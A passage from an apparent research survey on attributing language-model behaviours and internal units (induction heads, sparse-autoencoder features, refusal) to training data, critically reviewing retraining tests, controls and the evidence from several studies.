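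Deleting or upweighting the selected examples did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes it moved abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce the expected pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better, and its effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after fine-tuning on the rewritten responses.

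| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples beat rewriting random ones by 2 to 16 percentage points. Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. In Qwen3.5-2B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 75% to 64% when the bottom-ranked examples were rewritten.

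A second experiment, on OLMo2-7B's refusal of harmful requests, gave similar results. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the model's safety score was 84.1% with the original data. Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples lowered the score to 81.6%, and doubling the weight of the bottom-ranked ones raised it to 86.3%, the opposite of the expected effects. Deleting either group gave 82.5%. Rewriting the responses in the top-ranked examples to comply with the requests cut the score to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% for random examples. On another collection, WildJailbreak, the choice of examples made little difference, with the same rewriting giving scores of 33.4% for top-ranked examples and 34.6% for random ones.

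A positive influence score predicts that the original response encourages abstention, and a negative score predicts that it discourages abstention. But rewriting the responses at either end of the ranking as abstentions made the models abstain more, and in three of the four models the bottom-ranked examples had the larger effect. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking finds instructions, many of them about unanswerable questions, where a new response has a large effect. It does not confirm that the original responses influenced the models in the predicted direction.

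### A test in which removal worked

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and found that removing training data had clear effects. The models had 67 million parameters and learned from 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The researchers measured grammatical knowledge with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself".

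For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers set aside the training sentences that a filter identified as containing it. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model. This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency did, for every phenomenon and from all five initialisations. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

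For the five phenomena with enough examples, they also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon. This did less harm than removing the influential sentences that lacked it. Readers who judge a ranking by whether its top texts look relevant could therefore reject texts that matter.

Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas the studies with weak results fine-tuned models that may already have had the behaviour. This could explain much of the difference, and it is encouraging for MDA, which also studies pretraining. But Dai and colleagues measured outputs, not internal units. The largest drops also tended to be on phenomena where the original model was weakest, including one on which it scored only 31%. Some of these drops may reflect fragile behaviour specific to the test sentences. They also note that their experiment does not show that influence scores predict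 the size of an effect.

### Whether retraining is the right standard

One reply to the negative results, which Grosse and colleagues adopted, is that the damped formula describes a small adjustment near the current weights, not the outcome of retraining. Retraining without thousands of examples is a large change that can produce very different weights. Dai and colleagues accept this interpretation and treat influence as a measure of the trained model's sensitivity. On this view, a mismatch with retraining does not show that the formula is wrong.

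In another defence of influence scores, Luo and colleagues argue that the scores can identify good places to intervene even when they poorly predict the effect of reweighting. This makes them useful for changing a model's behaviour, which is different from explaining where the behaviour came from.

Neither reply removes the need for retraining in unit-level attribution. Influence functions can narrow millions of texts to a few thousand candidates, but we have to retrain without those candidates to test whether they formed the unit.

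### Controls for a retraining test

A convincing retraining test of a unit should include the following controls:

- Random groups of the same size, matched to the chosen texts for loss, length, domain and repetition. Texts with a high loss have large gradients, so masking them disturbs training more than masking easy texts does. Removing mostly XML changes the mixture of domains. For an induction head, matching for repetition is the strictest requirement, because it tests whether MDA does better than simply picking repetitive text. Simple methods can be hard to beat. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for training sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", all the top results from an ordinary keyword search contained the construction, compared with at most 30% for influence functions.
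- Several random seeds. If the chosen texts had no special effect, all five of Dai and colleagues' models would favour the prediction by luck with a probability of 1/32. With three models, the probability would be 1/8. Since different seeds can assign the same function to different heads, researchers have to identify the head and rank the texts again for each seed.
- An unrelated unit as a negative control. If the intervention weakens that unit just as much, it has probably harmed training in general. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's sentences lowered it by 0.3. For an induction head, a previous-token head is a poor control because the two work together. A head that plays no part in copying would be better.
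- The same total number of training steps. Deleting texts shortens training and repeating them lengthens it, which can also shift the schedule that sets the size of each update. Masking avoids this problem, as does replacing texts one for one.
- Separate data for selecting texts and evaluating the unit. Dai and colleagues ranked training sentences with one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another. For a head, this means new random sequences and preferably a different measure of its function.

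## Induction heads: which training data forms them

Chen and colleagues ran the fullest retraining test of a unit so far, on induction heads and previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used MDA to score every training sequence in each head's formation window, then retrained the models, masking the highest-scoring sequences in some runs and repeating them in others.

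### Masking and repeating the top-ranked sequences

For the strongest induction head in each model, the test had the following dimensions.

| Model | Sequences scored | Sequences selected | Share | Copies inserted at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% | 900 |
| Pythia-31M | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8% | 800 |
| Pythia-70M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% | 700 |
| Pythia-160M | 819,200 | 100,000 | 12.2% | 600 |

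For the masking run in Pythia-160M, the researchers used 80,000 sequences instead of 100,000. In the repetition runs, they inserted an extra copy of every selected sequence at the step shown. At Pythia's batch size, 100,000 sequences fill about 98 batches, so the model trained on the selected sequences for that long before returning to its normal data. Control runs masked or repeated the same number of random sequences.

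In all four models, masking the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head, while masking random ones made little difference. Repeating the selected sequences made the head's prefix-matching score rise sooner than repeating random ones did. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to their own top-ranked sequences.

In the two larger models, repetition also caused an early drop in the induction score. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of faster development. The unaltered 14M model's score dips slightly after its peak, so a head that peaks sooner should also dip sooner.

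Since every run used Pythia's original random seed, it is unclear how much the size of the effect would vary with a different initialisation.

### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Chen and colleagues call the selected sequences "necessary" for the head's development because masking them slowed it, and they treat the effect of repeating them as evidence of "sufficiency". But the altered models eventually reached similar scores. If a head forms without certain sequences, it didn't need them to form, though it may have needed them to form on schedule.

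The repetition runs do not show that the selected data is sufficient to form the head either, because the extra copies were added to the full training data, in which the head forms anyway. Testing sufficiency would require training one model on the selected tenth alone and another on a random tenth. The random baseline is essential because the head's score still rose substantially when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the data.

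They explain the convergence by saying that the head's formation is a "collective property" of the training data. The summary for general readers on Chen and colleagues' conference page is also more careful than the paper and claims only that they controlled the "emergence rate" of the circuits. The retraining results support that claim.

The convergence does not show that a model needs no repetitive text. The masking removed only about 10% of the sequences in the formation window and none outside it. Many of the remaining sequences also contained repetition, as did the data that followed.

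In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) suppressed induction patterns more thoroughly, which prevented the induction circuit from forming at all. They trained a language model with 3 million parameters and used susceptibilities to find a direction in the data that links induction patterns to the circuit. They then reweighted the training data along this direction from the start of training. Giving induction patterns more weight produced earlier and stronger induction heads. The two suppression results are consistent if the heads depend on a kind of pattern that is common in ordinary text, but not on any particular documents that contain it.

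### What the top-ranked sequences contain

The highest-scoring sequences for Pythia-14M look like material that a data-cleaning filter might discard. They include XML files with long encoded strings, program code, mathematical text in LaTeX, database rows, machine-generated logs with scrambled names, and nonsense such as "Aczg" repeated many times. They all contain a string that appears again after some other text.

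Among sequences with positive scores, the top tenth accounts for up to half of the total influence, and the rest is spread over a long tail. This is consistent with the retraining results, in which masking the top tenth slows the head's formation. Masking removes much of the estimated positive influence, but the sequences in the tail still contribute to forming the head. Some sequences have negative scores, but the positive scores add up to more.

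Chen and colleagues tested whether these sequences matter to one head or to induction in general by comparing the top-ranked sequences for three induction heads in Pythia-14M with those for three other heads. The lists for the induction heads overlapped heavily with one another but much less with those for the other heads. They also took the top 100,000 sequences for the strongest induction head and calculated their influence on every head in the model. The scores were about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads.

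Some of this agreement comes from the method. The induction heads share a unit score and a type of test sequence, so similar texts should score highly for all of them. The tenfold difference is also hard to interpret because the size of an influence score depends on the head's gradients and curvature, which vary between heads for unrelated reasons. Retraining provides better evidence, because masking or repeating the sequences selected for one induction head also weakened or strengthened the others. A list made for one head is therefore closer to a list for the induction mechanism than to one for that head alone. Even so, one head can take over another's function in larger models, so a change in one head need not mean the same change in the mechanism.

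Chen and colleagues also applied MDA to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top-ranked sequences for these models repeat a format more often than an exact string. Examples include an alphabetical list from "embassy" to "embolism", a list of numbered television episodes, a table of months and values, a list of search phrases about fashion stocks, and a text repeating "magnesium hydroxide chewable tablets" with different misspellings. Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition.

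The OLMo-2 models were not retrained, so this evidence shows only what the method ranks highly. Two differences other than model size could produce the same contrast. OLMo-2 learned from a different corpus, which may contain fewer encoded strings and more lists of search phrases. The maturity of the head also matters, because the scores for a mature head favour texts that correct its remaining errors, and these may involve looser patterns. Scoring a small and a large model on the same texts, at the same stage of the head's development, would separate these explanations from an effect of size.

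### Repetition and its reliability

Chen and colleagues tested whether MDA does more than pick out repetitive text by using a stricter control than random sequences. The control sequences had the same bigrams and trigrams (runs of two and three tokens) as MDA's selection. They also matched these to the selection for domain and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Inserting MDA's selection still promoted the induction head more than inserting the control sequences did.

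Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) manipulated repetition directly in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, and their results suggest what the control might have missed. They generated artificial training data from the word-pair statistics of English web text, controlling frequency (the proportion of tokens that complete a pattern A B ... A) and reliability (how often B then follows). They trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on each of 60 combinations of the two.

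Induction heads formed only when the combination was high enough. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary between success and failure,

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378},$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ the reliability required. If 10% of tokens complete the pattern A B ... A, then B has to follow about 37% of the time. If only 1% do, B has to follow about 89% of the time.

Reliability had more than twice as much effect as frequency in the fitted model. For example, 9% of tokens are a B that an induction head could have copied whether frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9 or the reverse, but the heads formed only when reliability was 0.9. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied would usually be wrong.

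This may be why encoded strings and tables rank so highly. When a token recurs in such a text, the same token usually follows it, whereas in ordinary prose "the" recurs constantly with different words after it. The matched control may therefore have a weakness. Two texts can contain the same repeated bigrams but differ in reliability, because in one of them the first token of each bigram is also followed by many other tokens. If MDA's selection still worked better after matching for reliability, the influence scores would reflect something that these simple statistics don't measure.

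Aoyama and colleagues also varied the proportion of natural-text training chunks that contained a repeated bigram. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it did not start rising significantly earlier. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeat, no induction heads formed, which agrees with Wang and Murfet's result that suppressing the pattern can prevent the heads. These results also make the effect of masking in Pythia harder to interpret, because a lower score at a given step could mean either a later start or a slower rise.

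The start itself depended on how much text the model processed per update. With batches of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the heads began to emerge after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates, whatever the size of the model. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this gives about step 390. The steep rise in Chen and colleagues' 14M model begins much later, at around step 1,200, and their formation windows end sooner in the larger models. But the formula rests on models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, so size may still matter below that range.

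### Other properties of the data

Repetition is not always enough to form induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues generated data in which each token was statistically independent of the one before, then imposed repeated bigrams on it. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the vocabulary had both word-like categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

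Interest in such distributions goes back to Chan and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers on sequences of images and labels. As Aoyama and colleagues summarise, the models learned to use the examples in their context, not just associations stored in their weights, when similar items appeared in clusters, when items in a class varied, and when class membership changed. The models learned to do both well only when the labels followed a Zipfian distribution. The clustering of similar items, called burstiness, may partly substitute for exact repetition. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that high burstiness was no longer necessary when the context contained exact copies.

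Other researchers have used even simpler data to isolate the incentive to copy. If each token depends only on the one before, with the same probabilities in every sequence, a model can learn those probabilities, and looking further back doesn't improve its predictions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a solution from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, in which certain trigger tokens are always followed by the same output token within a sequence. The model can then predict the output by finding the trigger's previous occurrence, and two-layer transformers trained on this data learn an induction circuit. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies how the diversity of such data determines whether a transformer learns to copy or adopts a shortcut.

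Data properties can affect some parts of the circuit more than others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected activations fixed throughout training and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the sudden formation of induction heads. These subcircuits help explain why the data affects when the heads form. MDA gives each sequence one score for the whole head, so it cannot show which subcircuit a sequence trained.

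One experiment suggests that random initial weights help determine which head becomes an induction head, while the data determine whether and how quickly it does. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which included information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the same model at its random initialisation. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, a small effect. The heads that responded most were also among the top five at the end of training.

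### Synthetic data from extracted patterns

Chen and colleagues also used the top-ranked sequences to generate new training data. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences for Pythia-14M and asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to describe the structure of each while ignoring its subject matter. After removing duplicates, they had about 900 patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a Python program for each pattern, and these programs generated the new sequences.

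The researchers inserted 100,000 synthetic sequences into Pythia-14M's training and 10,000 to 20,000 into the larger models' training. They compared induction scores at the end of the training interval.

| Model | Source of patterns | Baseline score | Score with synthetic data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | Pythia-14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
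| Pythia-70M | Pythia-14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.84% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.56% |

Patterns from the 14M model raised the score by about 0.05 in absolute terms in every model, so the percentages make the effect look more varied than it is. Since the altered models in the earlier experiments converged, a higher score at the end of this interval need not mean a stronger head at the end of training.

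In the 160M model, patterns from the 14M model worked better than patterns from the 160M model itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structures that promote induction heads are the same at every scale, so a small model can select data for a large one with less compute. The success of the 14M patterns in all four models supports this, but the weaker result for the 160M patterns doesn't, because if the useful structures were the same at both scales, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The difference is 0.037, which is small compared with the shifts between individual heads that data changes can cause in Pythia-160M. The two sets also went through separate rounds of pattern extraction and programming by a language model, and one round may have gone better.

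Another 25 runs on Pythia-14M compared different quantities of synthetic, natural top-ranked and random sequences. The synthetic data worked better than the natural data with up to 50,000 sequences, but worse with 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that each synthetic sequence is a purer example of repetition, but that the roughly 900 synthetic patterns offer too little variety when many sequences are used. Spreading the natural sequences over steps 900 to 1,400 was more effective than inserting them all at once.

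These results confirm that the structure of the training data matters more than its topic, but they are weak evidence for the influence scores, because repeated strings are easy to generate without the scores.

### Whether the same data trains the head and the ability

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying, in both small and large models. Chen and colleagues present their retraining experiments as "direct causal evidence" for this hypothesis. In the masking and repetition runs, they measured in-context learning on Wikipedia articles as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. The model gained less from context when masking weakened the induction head and more when repetition strengthened it.

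The researchers intervened on the data but not on the head. Training on files full of repeated strings favors any part of the model that uses earlier text, so masking those files could weaken the induction head and, separately, other components that improve predictions from context. The two measures would then fall together even if the head contributed nothing to the second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "latent confounders remain a possibility".

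Ablating the induction heads in both the normal and altered models would help separate these explanations. Suppose the in-context learning score at some step is −0.30 in the normal run and −0.40 in the run with repeated sequences. If ablation changed both scores to −0.10, the heads would account for the whole difference. If it changed them to −0.10 and −0.20, the difference would remain without the heads, so the extra data must have improved something else. Ablation is imperfect because other heads may compensate for the missing ones, but it would act directly on the proposed cause.

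Another difficulty is that the experiment measures the drop in loss between early and late tokens, which may mostly reflect copying because natural text is so repetitive. If so, the experiment shows only that data which improve a copying head also improve copying, which few researchers would dispute.

### Learning from context without copying

Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two models with 1 billion parameters on the Pile, using Pythia's settings. For one of them, they removed the incentive to copy by leaving out the loss on every token that completed a bigram from earlier in the same context, a method they call HAPAX. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss, but the model still received them as input.

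The method suppressed copying. At step 5,000, the normal model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the reduced training signal did not cause the drop. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads suppressed the token they attended to.

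But the HAPAX model could still learn from examples in its prompt. On 34 tasks in which the answer does not have to come from the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of other countries, the normal model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the HAPAX model 19.5%. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, so that copying could not help, the normal model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%. Both models also developed the ability at about the same time.

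By contrast, an early-versus-late measure similar to the one Chen and colleagues used improved suddenly in the normal model and got worse over training in the HAPAX model. When the researchers restricted the measure to tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared from the normal model, and the two models did not differ significantly. The standard measure therefore mostly tracks copying, and an improvement in it does not show that a model has become better at learning new tasks.

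The HAPAX experiment shows that a model can acquire the ability to learn from examples without the abrupt appearance of many strong induction heads, but it has limits. The main comparison uses one random seed, although two further seeds and a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy on some tasks was very low, averaging 4% and 6% on translation. The HAPAX model also kept some weaker heads with induction-like attention, so the experiment cannot show that such heads are useless for learning from examples.

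Function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, may be more important than induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the two types were distinct but correlated in Pythia and GPT-2 models. Şahin and colleagues, describing these results, report that function-vector heads mattered more for performance on few-shot tasks (tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt), while induction heads had a strong effect on the early-versus-late measure. The two types may also have a common origin, since some heads with high prefix-matching scores seemed to turn into other kinds of head later in training. Data that promote induction heads could then help few-shot learning indirectly, through heads that start as induction heads and later change type.

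The roles of induction heads and function-vector heads partly overlap. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads harmed predictions early in a text more than removing induction heads did. That effect then levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger. Both types also contributed to few-shot performance. Crosbie and Shutova (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues cite in support of their claim, found that removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. These ablations are compatible with the HAPAX result, because a normally trained model may come to rely on its induction heads for tasks that another model learns to solve without them.

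### Stronger heads without better learning

If induction heads cause in-context learning, adding data that strengthen them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted short snippets into natural text from the Pile, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural sequences, and this proportion fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, a mixture of both kinds, or no snippets. They trained each version with three seeds and gave all models of the same size the same number of training updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

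In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks and 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the model that received forward copies. This result does not fit Sabry and Belz's description of the increase in induction activity as reliable.

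Few-shot performance did not improve consistently at any size. Averaged over 14 standard benchmarks, the best version with snippets scored within 0.3 points of the natural-text model. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the smaller models scored similarly with or without snippets, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. With forward copies, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

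Sabry and Belz then tested whether the models depended on their induction heads by removing the top 2% of these heads in each layer, with a minimum of one per layer, and measuring the change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward copies, induction heads removed | Forward copies, random heads removed |
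|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every case, which supports a causal role for induction heads in these tasks. It also harmed the natural-text models more than those trained with copies. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces induction heads that the model depends on, whereas the snippets produce redundant ones.

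The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Removing random heads improved accuracy by 17% in the smallest natural-text model, so these measurements are noisy. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the natural-text model still depends more on its induction heads at 0.13 billion parameters (a difference of 39.6 points, compared with 12.2) and slightly more at 1 billion (15.5 compared with 11.9). At 0.5 billion, it depends less on them (10.4 compared with 14.1). Replacing natural text with snippets could also have harmed few-shot learning for reasons unrelated to induction heads.

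Despite these doubts, the study shows that more induction activity does not necessarily improve few-shot learning. Chen and colleagues' selected sequences might help few-shot learning more than random snippets do, because they are natural text and more varied. The researchers found that repeating them did no lasting harm to language modelling or factual recall, but neither test measures learning from examples. Few-shot tests on the altered Pythia models would, although these models have at most 160 million parameters and may perform too poorly for the differences to be informative. A larger model would be more suitable, but retraining it would take much more compute.

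## Tracing sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers fit an SAE's dictionary after the language model has finished training, so the model's training loss never acted on the dictionary's weights. Before tracing a feature to training texts, a researcher therefore has to decide what those texts are supposed to have formed.

A researcher could trace three things about an SAE feature that responds to LaTeX, the markup used for mathematical documents. Tracing the SAE's encoder and decoder weights for the feature would show which texts led the dictionary to include it. The researcher could also hold the feature's direction fixed and trace the language-model weights that make activations point along it when the text is LaTeX. The third target is the link between the feature and a behaviour, such as how much the feature's activity raises the probability of a closing dollar sign. A training text can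 change one of these without changing the other two.

### The SAE's own weights

Chen and colleagues list SAE features among the units that MDA can handle. For feature $k$, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ consists of the SAE's own weights for that feature, which are the encoder column that detects it and the decoder row that holds its direction. The unit score is either the feature's activation on texts that should trigger it or the accuracy of the SAE's reconstruction.

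MDA also needs the gradient of the training loss with respect to these weights, and its formula uses the language model's loss. If the SAE only reads the model's activations, that loss doesn't depend on the SAE, so every text has an influence of zero. Chen and colleagues do not say how they get a nonzero gradient. One way is to replace the activations at the SAE's layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so that the language model's loss depends on the SAE. Another is to use the loss that trained the SAE, which measures reconstruction error.

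Both approaches have the same limitation. With the reconstruction $\hat h_t = \sum_i \alpha_{i,t}\,\phi_i$ at position $t$, where $\phi_i$ are the dictionary's directions and $\alpha_{i,t}$ their strengths, the gradient for feature $k$'s direction is

$$\nabla_{\phi_k} L(z) = \sum_t \alpha_{k,t}\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat h_t$. Wherever the feature is inactive, $\alpha_{k,t}$ is zero and the position contributes nothing. The gradient for the encoder column also vanishes there, because a small change in the encoder does not switch the feature on. A text that never activates the feature therefore has an influence of exactly zero, apart from any extra loss terms that some SAEs use to revive unused features. Influence on the SAE's weights can only reorder the texts that already activate the feature.

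Chen and colleagues report three top-ranked training texts for each of two features in Pythia-70M. The texts for feature 9500 contain LaTeX expressions and symbolic notation. Those for feature 31939 are a list of short division problems, a chapter heading followed by the start of a story, and a book index with entries on *Australopithecus*, all with many line breaks. Chen and colleagues call these examples preliminary and qualitative, and they did not retrain the model without the texts.

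A list of the texts that activate a feature most strongly might look the same as MDA's ranking. Liu and Deng (2026) describe interpretations based on such lists as "correlational rather than mechanistic" in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, because the lists show when a feature is active but not what changes in the model's computation when it is suppressed. The lists also don't show which training examples formed the feature. To show that MDA improves on them, Chen and colleagues would have to compare its ranking with the activation ranking for the same feature, then retrain the model without the top texts from each.

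They would also need to compare feature 9500 with other units. LaTeX also ranks highly for the induction head in Pythia-14M, so it may simply produce large gradients in many parts of a model. The line-break texts for the other feature are some evidence against this, but six texts are too few to rule it out.

### The model weights behind a fixed direction

To ask how the language model came to represent LaTeX, a researcher can freeze the SAE and measure how strongly the model's activations match the feature's encoder column $e_k$:

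$$f_{\text{dir}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_k \cdot h_\ell\big(x^{(m)};\theta\big).$$

Here $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)}$ are test texts containing LaTeX, and $h_\ell$ is the residual vector at the SAE's layer, at a chosen position in each text. The score depends on $\theta$, the language model's own weights, and the ordinary training loss has a gradient with respect to the same weights. A text that never activates the feature can therefore now have an influence, for example by training an earlier layer to recognise backslashes. Such texts may matter a lot. When Dai and colleagues traced grammatical knowledge, removing influential sentences that lacked a construction did more harm than removing sentences that contained it.

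This target takes much more compute to trace. In Pythia-70M, one feature's encoder column and decoder row have 1,024 weights between them, and an attention head has 131,072. But a feature after the fourth layer depends on about 12.6 million weights, plus the token embeddings, because every earlier block adds to the residual stream. A researcher could include only one block, but would then miss training texts that affect the feature through the others.

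The score uses the match with $e_k$ instead of the feature's activation because many SAEs have a hard cutoff. A TopK SAE, for example, computes an encoder score for every feature and keeps only the $k$ largest. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. A feature just below the cutoff has an activation of zero and no gradient, and its activation jumps when a slight rise in its encoder score takes it past the cutoff.

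Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much these jumps matter by setting one feature to zero and observing the SAE at the next layer. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, zeroing a feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs that keep every positive encoder score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%. Li changed activations rather than weights, but a training step that shifts the activations could cause the same jumps.

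A score based on the encoder column covers only half of what a feature does. Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair, with an encoder column that reads from the residual stream and a decoder row that writes to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features have encoder columns that match groups of related input tokens. Almost no early-layer features have decoder rows that promote a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half of the features in the last layer do.

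Liu and Deng tested some of these output effects by setting features to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing a feature changed the logit of its associated token more than zeroing another feature of matched size in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

For an early feature that recognises LaTeX, $f_{\text{dir}}$ may capture most of its role. A late feature that promotes closing dollar signs needs a score that includes its effect on the output. With the SAE frozen, that effect depends on the layers after the SAE, so the weights to trace are in those layers. Training them could also strengthen or weaken a feature's link to a behaviour without changing when the feature is active.

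### Symbolic MDA and the link to a behaviour

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) traces the links between features and refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. Behaviours such as refusal may have no known circuit for MDA to score, so Symbolic MDA builds a simple statistical model, called a symbolic policy, that predicts refusal from SAE features. It then attributes changes in the policy's coefficients to training examples.

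They first looked for a layer where refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. At layer 10, removing the direction stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. They then trained an SAE with 12,288 features at that layer on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful. They kept the 75 features whose average activation differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts.

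For $n$ evaluation prompts, let $X$ be the $n \times 75$ table of feature activations and $y$ the list of log-probabilities that the response begins with "I can't". About 88% of the model's refusals fit this pattern. Habibi and colleagues predict $y$ from $X$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$w = U^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I.$$

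Each entry of $w$ measures how much the predicted log-probability rises when one feature becomes more active and the others stay the same. The penalty $\lambda$, chosen by cross-validation, is 5.

The training examples are 200 pairs of a prompt and a response. Half refuse a harmful prompt and half answer a harmless one. For each pair, Habibi and colleagues take one gradient step from the original model and run the evaluation prompts through the altered model. They record the change in the log-probabilities, $\Delta y$, and the change in the residual stream at layer 10, which they convert into a change in feature activations, $\Delta X$, using the frozen SAE. To first order, the coefficients then change by

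$$\Delta w \approx U^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{\Delta X^\top y - (\Delta X^\top X + X^\top \Delta X)\,w}_{\text{activation pathway}} + \underbrace{X^\top \Delta y}_{\text{output pathway}}\Big].$$

The activation pathway covers changes in how the model represents the prompts. The output pathway covers changes in its tendency to refuse them.

Unlike MDA, this method does not correct for the curvature of the loss, so it measures the effect of one plain training step. It is also slow for large datasets. With 200 pairs and 5,000 evaluation prompts, it processes a million prompts, whereas MDA needs one gradient per training text. Because the SAE and its 75 features exist before any of the steps, none of the 200 pairs can have formed them. Symbolic MDA traces how fine-tuning changes the use of existing features.

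### A regression with one feature

Suppose there is one feature and two prompts. The feature's activations are $x = (1, 2)$, the refusal values are $y = (1, 3)$, and $\lambda = 1$. (Real log-probabilities are never positive, but small positive numbers are easier to follow.) The coefficient is

$$w = \frac{x \cdot y}{x \cdot x + \lambda} = \frac{1 + 6}{5 + 1} \approx 1.17.$$

If a training step raises the second refusal value from 3 to 4, the coefficient rises by 0.33 to $9/6 = 1.5$, even though the feature's activations have not changed.

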